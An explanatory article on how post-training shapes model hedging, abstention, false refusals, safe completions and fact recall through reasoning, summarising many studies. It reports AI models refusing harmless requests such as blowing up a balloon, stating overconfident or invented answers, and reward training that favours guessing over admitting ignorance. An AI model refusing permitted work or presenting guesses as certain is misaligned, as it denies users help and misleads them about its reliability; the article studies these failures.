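Preference tuning can undo some of this work, because the people who compare replies tend to penalize expressions of doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) counted hedges and expressions of certainty in GPT-3 models at three stages of training. Hedges were more common than expressions of certainty in the base model and after supervised tuning, but this reversed after RLHF. Llama 2 models showed the same reversal overall from base to chat versions, although the smallest chat model still hedged more often than it expressed certainty.

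The hedges had carried some information about which answers were right. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine chat models from 2023 to express how certain they were on MMLU questions, 53% of the answers expressed with certainty were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. Without such a prompt, the models mostly gave plain answers that expressed neither certainty nor doubt. In a separate experiment, people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers introduced by phrases such as "I'm certain". A model that stops hedging therefore sounds certain even if it never says it is.

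In four public datasets of preference judgements, Zhou and colleagues found hedges in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so raters seem to favour plain statements over emphatic ones. The difference for hedges is small and could partly reflect the quality of the replies, since an unsure writer may also write a worse answer.

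The bias was much clearer in a reward model (the scoring model used in RLHF) trained on these datasets. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities with different opening phrases. Its average score was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for openings that expressed certainty and −1.86 for hedges.

Even a slight preference among raters can have a large effect on the tuned model. Suppose raters choose the plain version of a reply over the hedged version 55% of the time. Reward models normally treat the difference between two scores as the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other, so the plain version scores higher by

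ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2.

Preference tuning balances this score against a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. The best solution multiplies the odds of the plain version by e^(0.2/β). With β = 0.1, that is a factor of about 7.4, so a model that hedged half of the time before tuning would hedge about 12% of the time afterward. The same calculation applies to DPO, which aims for the same solution.

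Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favor stated confidence regardless of a reply's quality. They took pairs of identical replies, added a high confidence score (7 to 10 out of 10) to one copy and a low score (0 to 3) to the other, and had reward models choose between them. The models consistently chose the copy with the higher score, even for replies that human raters had rejected, where low confidence would have been more appropriate.

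On a set of common-sense questions, two models trained with RLHF or DPO mostly stated confidence near the top of the scale, while the supervised models they were trained from used more of its range. Stated confidence is a number the model writes in its reply. It can differ from semantic confidence, which measures how often the model's repeated answers agree in meaning.

The effect of standard RLHF on calibration is less clear than Leng and colleagues suggest. In their results for Llama 3 8B, it narrowed the gap between stated confidence and accuracy in 9 of 12 comparisons, although they write that it made calibration worse. On grade-school mathematics with written reasoning, the gap fell from 0.44 to 0.26 while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. A model that always states high confidence will look better calibrated when it becomes more accurate, even if it is no better at recognizing its mistakes.

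Better evidence comes from a version of RLHF in which some prompts asked for a confidence score and the ordinary reward model rated the replies. After this training, when Llama 3 8B answered directly, its confidence scores barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On science questions, a correct answer had a higher confidence score than a wrong one about 50% of the time (counting ties as half), which is chance level. The figure was 61% before RLHF and 65% after standard RLHF.

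Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. They retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on replies that raters had chosen and low confidence on replies they had rejected. Alternatively, they kept the reward model and adjusted its output:

reward = r + 2(r − a)(s − 0.5),

where r is the score for the reply without its confidence statement, a is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If a reply scores 1 point above average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to the reward. If it scores 1 point below average, the same statement subtracts 0.8 and stating 10% adds 0.8.

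On the common-sense questions, this adjustment reduced the calibration gap for Llama 3 8B's direct answers from 0.17 with standard RLHF to 0.05, at nearly the same accuracy. But it relies on the reward model to score answers accurately, and reward models also have gaps in their knowledge. When Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge correctness using unfamiliar examples that were all correct, the models tended to score wrong answers to unfamiliar test questions as correct too. Tuning against such a model would reward invented facts on unfamiliar subjects.

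### Wrong answers in place of avoidance

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Lexin Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for the combined effect of these pressures in released GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models. They sorted replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant, counting any reply that did not answer the question as avoidant, even if it was not an abstention. As developers made the models larger and tuned them to follow instructions, wrong answers replaced avoidant ones. Some of the avoidant replies that disappeared may have been irrelevant text from early models rather than admissions of ignorance.

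Only some newer models follow this pattern. OpenAI's o4-mini does, since it almost never abstained on SimpleQA and gave mostly wrong answers. But gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half of the questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already left about a third unattempted in 2024. Post-training can therefore move the mix in either direction. The two OpenAI models also went through reinforcement learning for reasoning, so their results cannot be attributed to instruction and preference tuning alone.

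### Signals for known and unknown names

To abstain at the right time, a model needs to tell familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones, and base models appear able to do this before any post-training. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) found signals in a base model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) that indicate whether it recognizes a person, place or work. The same signals affect abstention in the chat version. Artificially strengthening the "unknown" signal can make the chat model abstain on subjects it knows, and strengthening the "known" signal can make it invent facts about subjects it doesn't know.

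This fits the results of Kang and colleagues' experiment with "I don't know" targets. If the base model already distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar subjects, consistent examples only have to teach it to link abstention to that distinction. Randomly placed abstentions don't teach this link.

Activations also contain information about whether an individual answer is false. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers to detect false answers from the activations of five open models. Given one false and one sound answer, the classifiers identified the false one between 69% and 89% of the time, depending on the model. A model can therefore give a false answer without hedging even when its activations contain evidence against it.

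Anthropic found a related mechanism in one of its Claude models in March 2025. A circuit that produces "I don't know" was active by default, and a familiar name switched it off, according to Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026). The model therefore answered a question about a famous basketball player but abstained when the name was unfamiliar.

The mechanism fails when the model recognizes a name but does not know the particular fact requested. When asked for a paper by a well-known researcher, Claude named a famous paper that the researcher had not written. Anthropic's researchers think at least some hallucinations arise this way.

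Questions about obscure details of well-documented people should be especially likely to trigger this error. For example, SimpleQA asks about Bernard Comrie's marriage, and a model's training data may include a lot about his linguistics but nothing about his wedding. Telling the model to abstain may not be enough to prevent the error. In May 2025, researchers asked a DeepSeek model for a colleague's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. Misleading familiarity with the name could explain those answers, but the researchers did not examine the model's activations.

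## Safety refusals and partial answers

Safety tuning is a second source of non-answers. It trains models to decline harmful requests, such as those for help with violence, fraud or finding a stranger's private details. It also causes some false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) asked a safety-tuned Llama model how to blow up a house and how to blow up a balloon, and it declined both requests.

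Models refuse harmless requests for a reason similar to why they guess or abstain on unfamiliar questions. They learn which kind of reply goes with which kind of request. If most training requests containing "kill" or "blow up" are paired with a refusal, the model can lower its loss by refusing whenever those words appear. Unless the training data also include enough harmless requests with the same words, the model doesn't have to learn what makes a request harmful.

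### Refusal statements and reasons

Replies in safety datasets typically open with a stock refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and then explain what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim tested which part causes false refusals. They tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. The target replies to the harmful requests contained the refusal statement, the reason or both. A reply with only the reason might point out that counterfeiting money is illegal and carries severe penalties, without declining to help.

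They then gave the models harmless questions that sound dangerous, taken from the test sets XSTest and OKTest. The table shows the share that each model refused.

| Base model | Refusal statement only | Reason only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 35% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 45% | 24% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46% | 32% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58% | 29% | 53% |

Training on reasons alone produced the fewest false refusals in every model but made the models slightly less safe. They complied with up to 6% of the prompts in two test sets of harmful requests, compared with up to 5% for the other versions. Reasons that named the requested action worked better than vague ones about "this kind of behavior". Llama's false-refusal rate was 25% with specific reasons and 37% with vague ones.

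More safety data increased false refusals when the replies contained only refusal statements. Llama's rate rose from 54% to 82% as the number of harmful examples grew from 256 to 2,048. When the replies contained only reasons for refusing, the rate stayed at about a third for Llama but rose from 29% to 44% for Qwen.

Kim and Kim attribute the effect to stock phrases that the models come to associate with particular words. To test this, they used reasons alone for most harmful requests and added a refusal statement only when the request contained a chosen word. When the word was "steal", Mistral's compliance with harmless questions about stealing fell from 68% to 40%. The effect sometimes extended beyond the chosen word. Llama's compliance with harmless questions about money fell whichever of the five words they chose.

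The wording of a refusal may matter less than whether every refusal opens the same way. Kim and Kim replaced the refusal statement with "Thank you for asking!" and kept the reason. Llama's false refusal rate was still 55%, close to the 60% with a refusal statement, and Mistral's was just as high as before. Qwen's fell more, from 53% to 35%. A fixed opening seems to mark safety replies as a separate class, which a few words in the request can then trigger.

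These percentages overstate how often a user would get no help. Kim and Kim's automatic judge counted a reply to a harmless question as a refusal if it contained any disclaimer or ethical caution, even when a full answer followed. For harmful requests, it did the opposite and counted any attempt to provide the information as compliance. The experiments also used far less data than developers do. Under the same judge, Meta's released Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused only 17% of the harmless questions.

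### What reasoning changes

Prompting models to reason before answering made little difference to false refusals in Kim and Kim's experiments. None of their tuned models' false-refusal rates changed by more than 5 percentage points, and some went up. A reasoning trace could give a model the chance to notice that a request only resembles a harmful one. But these models had learned how to reply to harmful requests from examples without traces, so the prompt gave them no new way to judge a request.

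In models trained to write traces, the content of the trace influences whether the model refuses. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested four open reasoning models on 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. Each model wrote five separate traces per prompt, then five final replies from each trace. An automatic evaluator scored every reply from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

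Yamaguchi and colleagues found that fixing the reasoning trace substantially reduced the average variation in scores. If refusal or compliance were determined before a model began to reason, replies from the same trace would vary about as much as replies from different traces. All four models had prompts close to the opposite extreme, where one trace always leads to a refusal and another always leads to compliance. In that extreme case, the standard deviation of the scores is 0.5 across both traces together but 0 within each one.

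Chance explains only a small part of this reduction. If a model refused a prompt at random half of the time, dividing 25 replies into groups of five would lower the average standard deviation only from about 0.49 to 0.43. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the average standard deviation within a trace was 0.003, although this model also varied least to begin with because it refused so many of the prompts.

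The experiment does not show that reasoning makes refusals more accurate. A reasoning trace can lead a model to the right or wrong decision. Also, a tester who runs each borderline prompt only once may record a refusal where another run would have produced an answer.

The content of a reasoning trace depends on training. OpenAI trained its o1 and o3 models with deliberative alignment. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes this method and a modified version of it. In the original method, developers add the relevant safety policy to a prompt and have a reasoning model consult it before answering. They then remove the policy from the prompt and train a new model to reproduce the trace and the answer, so that it learns to recall the policy as it reasons.

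Even so, o3 was inconsistent. Yuan and colleagues used two wordings to request the same technical information about igniting fireworks, one of which sounded more suspicious. The model answered one in full and refused the other.

### Safe completions

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a web article on the same work, points out that someone who asks how much energy is needed to ignite a fireworks display may be preparing for a holiday or building explosives. Researchers call such requests dual-use. A model that can only refuse them or answer them in full will either fail many legitimate users or help some dangerous ones.

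With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI moved to a method it calls safe completion, which is based on the safety of the reply rather than the user's apparent intent. Under the policy on wrongdoing, the test used to be whether the user was seeking instructions, and is now whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may give a broad overview of common methods of car theft but not a detailed guide. It should still refuse if a user states an intention to cause harm.

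Supervised training teaches the model to choose between a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

reward = helpfulness × safety,

where both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general explanation scores 0.6 and 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favors the general explanation. Helpfulness includes the value of safer alternatives, which means that a refusal can also earn more by explaining itself and suggesting something else.

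The change moves replies out of two older categories and into a new one.

| Request | Trained to comply or refuse | Trained on safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Full answer | Full answer |
| Dual-use, with innocent wording | Full answer | General answer |
| Dual-use, with suspicious wording | Refusal | General answer |
| Clearly harmful | Bare refusal | Refusal with reasons and alternatives |

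The table shows the intended behavior. A general answer is not a hedge, because the model can state everything in it with certainty. It is also not an abstention or a full refusal, so a test that records only answers and refusals has no suitable category for it.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Those two models differ in many other ways, so a comparison of two smaller models that differed only in their safety training is better evidence. In that comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on harmless and malicious ones.

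In the same pair, the helpfulness of safe replies to malicious prompts rose by over 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. This probably reflects more informative refusals rather than more compliance, because a bare refusal scores 1, safety advice 2 and a concrete alternative 3.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, also compared the two models on prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, with the rest tied.

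A general answer can still be dangerous. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from several developers, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 115 tasks. Each task had a harmless, a dual-use and a malicious version. They sorted the dual-use replies by the kind of help given and had another model judge their safety.

| Reply to dual-use prompts | Share of replies | Judged unsafe |
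|---|---|---|
| General answer on the original topic | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer | 22% | 52% |

Outright refusals make up the remaining 2% or so. Counting only refusals would therefore make these models appear to comply almost always, even though over half of their replies answer a different, safer question.

Uppaal and colleagues conclude that leaving out procedural detail does not reliably remove the risk, since an abstract answer can still reveal a weak point or explain how an attack works. One weakness of the comparison is that models may give general answers mainly to the riskier requests. The judge's harm ratings were also imprecise. On dual-use prompts, they differed from people's ratings by an average of 0.78 points on a 0-to-3 scale, while people's ratings differed from one another by 0.56.

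The models also remained sensitive to small changes in wording. Uppaal and colleagues gave each model five versions of every dual-use prompt, all with the same meaning. In about a quarter of cases, some versions received safe replies and others unsafe ones.

### Measuring both kinds of mistake

A model can have a low false-refusal rate simply because it refuses few requests of any kind. In Kim and Kim's tests, the released Mistral 7B Instruct refused only 11% of the harmless questions but complied with 69% of the requests in one harmful set and 78% in the other. A safety benchmark therefore has to include both harmless and harmful requests.

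XSTest does this with 450 prompts, but Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, which covers 81 models, lists it as saturated, meaning that scores are too high to distinguish the best models. Those models now have little trouble with questions that merely contain an alarming word.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, introduced a broader Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026). The index combines five evaluations, one of which tests whether refusals hold up when a user tries to get around them. It averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on the refusals, because a model that refused everything would rank first if only harmful requests counted.

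The weighting suits the harms the index covers, which almost everyone condemns and which have no legitimate use. It also means that two models can have the same score when one refuses more harmful requests and the other answers more harmless ones. Readers need to see the two rates separately to compare the models' false refusals.

Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services but runs open models without any separate safety filters. A commercial model's refusal may therefore come from a filter instead of the model, and a gap between commercial and open models need not reflect a difference in training.

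Refusal counts also depend on how refusals are detected. The index includes a version of OR-Bench, which contains both toxic prompts and harmless but sensitive ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page describes a public sample for which a program identifies refusals by searching for typical phrases. Such a program could count a reply as an answer when it only explains why the request is dangerous.

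### Refusals in tests of knowledge

Safety rules affect factual tests mainly through questions about people. OpenAI's safety training covers private and sensitive information, and SimpleQA grades a privacy refusal as "not attempted", the same as an admission of ignorance. A partial answer can also get this grade. If a model is asked whom Bernard Comrie married and describes only his career, SimpleQA's grader should mark the reply as not attempted, even though the model neither refused nor admitted ignorance.

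The Safety Index cannot separate these cases because it leaves out data privacy, which Artificial Analysis excluded because the right response depends heavily on context. If a developer relaxes its privacy rules, its model may answer more questions about people, both correctly and incorrectly, without any change in its knowledge.

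## How reasoning traces produce more correct answers

Post-training can change which questions a model attempts without changing what it knows, while a reasoning trace can increase how much of that knowledge the model uses in its answers. This benefit is easy to understand in mathematics, where each written step makes the next one easier. It is harder to explain for a question such as whom Bernard Comrie married, because no chain of deductions leads to the name. Writing out reasoning first would seem unnecessary for a model that knows the name and useless for one that doesn't.

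Models answer factual questions better after reasoning. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) compared the answers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with and without a reasoning trace. The model answered 45% of TriviaQA questions correctly when forced to leave the trace empty and 60% when it reasoned. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, its accuracy rose from 25% to 31%. Reasoning probably helps because models store many facts that they cannot readily produce without it.

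### Stored facts and recallable facts

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions for each. One of these facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another group.

To find out whether a model has stored this, they give it the Wikipedia passage up to the word before "Bobby Paterson" and have it continue the text, or they follow the passage with a question about the bassist. The model must respond without reasoning. To test recall, they take the passage away and ask four questions, two about the bassist's name and two about the band's. The model answers every question eight times. If g is the share of correct answers among those that are clearly right or wrong, then a fact is

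- stored if g > 0.5 on at least one of the two questions with the passage
- recallable if g > 0.5 on all four questions without it.

One success under favorable conditions is enough to show that a model has stored a fact, but a model that can recall the fact should also do so when the question's wording or direction changes. A model can therefore fail the recall test even if it answers some of the four questions correctly. The storage test is also imperfect because a passage may help a model infer a fact it never stored, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

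The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to directly recall a quarter to a third of them. The main difficulty was recalling obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth, but it directly recalled 63% of the stored facts from the obscure pages and 85% from the popular ones. GPT-5 directly recalled 83% of its stored facts when the question followed Wikipedia's order and 74% when the question reversed it. The reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so models could recognize answers they failed to produce.

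Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts from obscure pages by 20 percentage points, and from popular pages by 11. Across the models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with under 20% of the facts they had not stored. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps models recall facts they have already stored. The comparison does not fully rule out inference, because a model that has not stored a fact probably also lacks the related facts needed to infer it. But retrieval is the simpler explanation for one-step facts like these.

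Reasoning made most of the GPT-5 and Gemini models more likely to be right in nearly all of their eight attempts. More varied answers alone would not explain this, because they would only make a correct answer more likely to turn up by luck. The Gemma 3 models, which had no special training in reasoning and were only prompted to think step by step, became more likely to produce at least one correct answer but less likely to be correct consistently. The gain in consistency may therefore depend on training, although these model families differ in many other ways.

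### The limit of recall

A fact that a model fails to give once might appear on the tenth attempt or never. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for this limit in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched on and off. They used SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions, which ask, for example, who wrote a given book. They sampled 100 answers to each question and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If each attempt has a probability p of being right,

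pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 2% chance of answering a question correctly on each try (pass@1), the chance that at least one of 100 tries is correct (pass@100) is 87%. If the chance per try is 0.01%, pass@100 is only 1%. Pass@k with a large k therefore separates answers that a model gives rarely from answers that it practically never gives.

Reasoning's advantage in pass@k lasted up to 100 attempts and often widened. In some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, pass@k nearly doubled. If reasoning only made fairly likely answers more likely, its advantage would shrink as k grew, so it also led the model to some correct answers that it would otherwise almost never have given. The benefit to a user is smaller than these gains, because someone who receives 100 different answers still has to find out which one is right.

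Breaking questions into parts does not seem to explain the improvement. About 90% of SimpleQA Verified questions need only one step, and Gekhman and colleagues found no clear sign that reasoning helped more on the more complex ones. With so few complex questions, however, they could have missed a moderate difference.

### Extra computation

A language model performs a fixed sequence of calculations for each token, so writing more tokens before the answer gives it more calculation, whatever the tokens mean. To test whether the extra calculation alone helps, Gekhman and colleagues replaced each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and had the model answer from there.

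| Text before the answer | SimpleQA Verified, correct | EntityQuestions, correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary trace | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The comparison is approximate because the figures for ordinary traces leave out about 3% of the questions, but meaningless text still seems to produce most of the improvement in single answers. Over repeated attempts, ordinary reasoning did better than any amount of meaningless text.

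In reasoning mode, repeating "Let me think." helped more than writing it once, so length has an effect beyond any benefit of the mode itself, in which the model may have had more training. For example, when asked when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 without reasoning and was also wrong after a single filler sentence. It gave the correct year, 2018, after the long filler and after its ordinary trace, which contained little except a restatement of the question and a plan to search the web. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit of filler grew up to about 2,000 tokens and declined from about 4,000.

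### Related facts

Real traces for these questions tend to list possible answers, recall facts about the subject or describe searches that the model cannot run. They rarely contain deductions. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that recalling related facts makes the answer easier for the model to recall, much as thinking of related things can help a person remember a name.

Researchers extracted the facts from each reasoning trace and deleted any that repeated the question or revealed the answer. They then gave the remaining list to the same model with reasoning off. The list helped much more than filler of similar length and recovered most of reasoning's gain in pass@k. When they turned reasoning on and replaced the trace with the list, the model did as well on EntityQuestions as with full reasoning, using far less text.

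For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, the model answered "Jitari Malla." With reasoning on, it listed all ten kings in its trace and reached the correct answer, Birendra. It still answered correctly with reasoning off when given the list without the tenth king. When filler replaced the list, it named the seventh king.

Some of the remaining facts mentioned the correct answer in another context, which could have been a hint. Deleting these facts reduced the benefit, but the rest of the list still helped more than filler. The effects of computation and content probably overlap, since each can reproduce much of the improvement without the other.

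### False facts in the trace

A model recalls the intermediate facts in its reasoning trace from the same memory as its answers, so some of them are false. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in 100 traces per question. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the traces with only true facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

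These differences exaggerate the harm, because an obscure subject makes both the intermediate facts and the answer more likely to be wrong. The researchers therefore also compared traces with false facts to clean traces for the same question, using questions with at least ten of each. They plotted the accuracy of the traces with false facts against that of the clean ones. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where a slope of 1 would mean that false facts made no difference.

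This evidence is weaker than it looks. With only ten clean traces, the random error in their accuracy is large, and that error also flattens a fitted line. A false fact may also result from failed recall rather than cause the wrong answer. Inserting false facts into otherwise identical traces would be a better test.

The harm could arise because whatever a model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the answer. Ma and Hewitt give the example of asking gpt-oss-20b who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, a book by Rudyard Kipling. In its trace, the model first suggested Rabindranath Tagore, then a Pakistani writer named Abdul Hamid. It repeated the second name several times and gave it as the answer.

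Choosing better traces could avoid some of these errors. In a simulation by Gekhman and colleagues, accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was 27.9% across all traces, 30.2% across those that recalled any facts and 31.3% across those that recalled only true ones. Selecting traces this way would not be practical in ordinary use, because a system that can search the web to check every intermediate fact could look up the answer instead. Rewarding traces with true facts during training would be more realistic.

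### Training models to recall facts

Most reinforcement learning for reasoning uses mathematics and code, which may not teach a model how to search its memory. Ma and Hewitt found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt slightly improved reasoning models' factual recall but generally not their mathematics. They took this as a sign that the models were not yet reasoning about facts as well as they could.

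They then trained gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA with RLVR. A reply earned 1 point if it exactly matched a reference answer, 0.5 if it contained one among other words, and 0 otherwise, minus 0.1 for incorrect formatting. The table shows how often the model's answer contained the reference answer.

| Test set | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 34.9% |
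| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.1% |

The SimpleQA difference was not statistically significant. Exact matches on TriviaQA rose much more, from 36.5% to 63.6%, but much of that increase must come from the model learning the expected answer format. Supervised training on the model's own successful traces had a smaller effect, raising TriviaQA accuracy to 63.8%.

The training did not visibly improve the reasoning. The average trace on TriviaQA grew from 94 to 107 tokens, but the model often just reached the right answer sooner. For example, its whole trace after training for the question about *Plain Tales from the Hills* was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling."

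The reward may therefore improve recall directly. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions without a reasoning trace, rewarding only correct answers. They removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training set. Accuracy still rose by an average of about 27% in relative terms, and Llama 3.1 8B went from 30% to 46% on Natural Questions. SimpleQA was again the exception, and none of the models improved meaningfully on it. The models almost never answered its questions correctly during training, so the reward had little to reinforce.

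Yang and colleagues also measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. On Natural Questions, one or two attempts after training were often as good as 16 or 32 before it, but the difference had mostly disappeared by 256 attempts. The reward seems mainly to have made the models more likely to give correct answers that they could already reach with enough attempts. In Gekhman and colleagues' tests, reasoning kept its advantage through 100 attempts, so it may do more than that, although the two studies used different models and questions.

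Neither training scheme rewarded abstentions, so they may become rarer as correct answers increase.

### An example with 100 questions

Calderon and colleagues' results for GPT-5 show roughly how many more questions a model can answer correctly when it reasons. The table counts each fact as one question and rounds the shares so that they total 100. The study left abstentions out of its grades, so the table's split between wrong answers and abstentions is invented.

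| What the model has | Questions | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored fact, direct recall | 62 | 62 correct | 62 correct |
| Stored fact, recall only with reasoning | 21 | 14 wrong, 7 abstentions | 21 correct |
| Stored fact, no recall | 12 | 8 wrong, 4 abstentions | 8 wrong, 4 abstentions |
| No stored fact, but a successful inference or guess | 1 | 1 wrong | 1 correct |
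| No stored fact and no successful inference | 4 | 3 wrong, 1 abstention | 3 wrong, 1 abstention |
| Total | 100 | 62 correct, 26 wrong, 12 abstentions | 84 correct, 11 wrong, 5 abstentions |

Reasoning turns 15 wrong answers and 7 abstentions into correct answers, nearly all about facts the model had stored. Sixteen questions remain without a correct answer. For 12 of them, the model has stored the fact but still cannot retrieve it, and better training might help. The other four need new information, from either more training text or a search.

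The example is somewhat optimistic. Reasoning occasionally makes a model miss a fact it could recall directly, and it may turn the five remaining abstentions into wrong answers. Wikipedia facts are also easier than SimpleQA's, so a harder test would leave more questions in the last three rows.

Reasoning for longer is unlikely to produce correct answers to many of the remaining questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 models at different reasoning lengths. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy. Some reasoning can be better than none, but the benefit of adding more soon levels off. Zhao and colleagues point out that a trace comes entirely from the question and the model's parameters, so if neither contains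 information about a stranger's birthday, a longer trace cannot supply it.

### Finding a true comparison without reasoning

All of these gains are measured against answers that are supposed to be direct, but many models write out their reasoning in those answers anyway. Both sides of the comparison then include reasoning, which makes the measured gain too small.

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, compared two ways of getting a direct answer. They either requested one by telling the model to give only its final answer, or forced one by writing the opening of the answer and stopping the model after at most 16 more tokens. On competition mathematics, 43% of the requested answers from 29 open models ran past 16 tokens, and about two-thirds of those contained a reasoning step.

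Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode switched off, gave long answers to 79% of the competition problems. Prompting it to reason step by step improved its accuracy by 2.7 points over its requested answers and by 16.0 over its forced ones. The long answers account for most of the difference. If they are as accurate as answers with deliberate reasoning, and short ones are as accurate as forced answers, then

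gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − share of long answers) × gain over forced answers.

For Qwen4-Max this gives 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points. Models differ in how often they reason without being asked, so the choice of comparison also changed which model appeared to benefit more in about a fifth of model pairs.

Stricter instructions not to reason do not solve the problem. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, gave strict answer-only instructions to five models whose reasoning modes were off. On open-ended tasks, only about 40% of the replies contained nothing but an answer, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. Researchers can instead force an answer by beginning the model's reply and cutting it short, but this can disrupt the answer for reasons unrelated to reasoning. Ariel and colleagues accept that neither method isolates the effect of reasoning. The comparison is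 harder still with the newest flagship models from three leading developers, because users can no longer switch reasoning off.

The gain of 16.0 points comes from mathematics, and the problem may be smaller for factual recall. Lei and colleagues found that models could more easily give only an answer when the question looked factual. But Ma and Hewitt's results suggest that a model with an empty trace does not always answer directly. When the trace was forced to stay empty, Olmo 3 7B Think's accuracy on a set of competition problems fell from 86% to 72%, whereas gpt-oss-20b's fell from 81% to 26%. Olmo was probably reasoning in its answers instead. If it did the same on TriviaQA, where its accuracy was 41% without a trace and 55% with one, the benefit of reasoning is larger than those 14 points.

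## How reinforcement learning for reasoning reduces abstention

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards only correct final answers, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected reward (0.05) than an abstention (0). A benchmark that ranks finished models by accuracy alone favors guessing in the same way, but the training reward also changes the model a little with every update.

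### From a lucky guess to a habit

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for this training. The model writes several replies to the same question, and the algorithm compares each reply's reward with the group's average. It then makes replies with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

Suppose a model writes eight replies to a hard question. Four are abstentions and four are guesses, one of which is right. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and any other reply earns 0, the average reward is 0.125. The correct guess is 0.875 above the average, and each of the other seven replies is 0.125 below it. The four guesses together get 0.875 − 3 × 0.125 = +0.5, and the four abstentions get −0.5. The update makes guessing more likely overall, although three of the four guesses were wrong. Standard GRPO also divides by the group's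 standard deviation, which is 0.33 here, so the correct guess would have about three times the effect.

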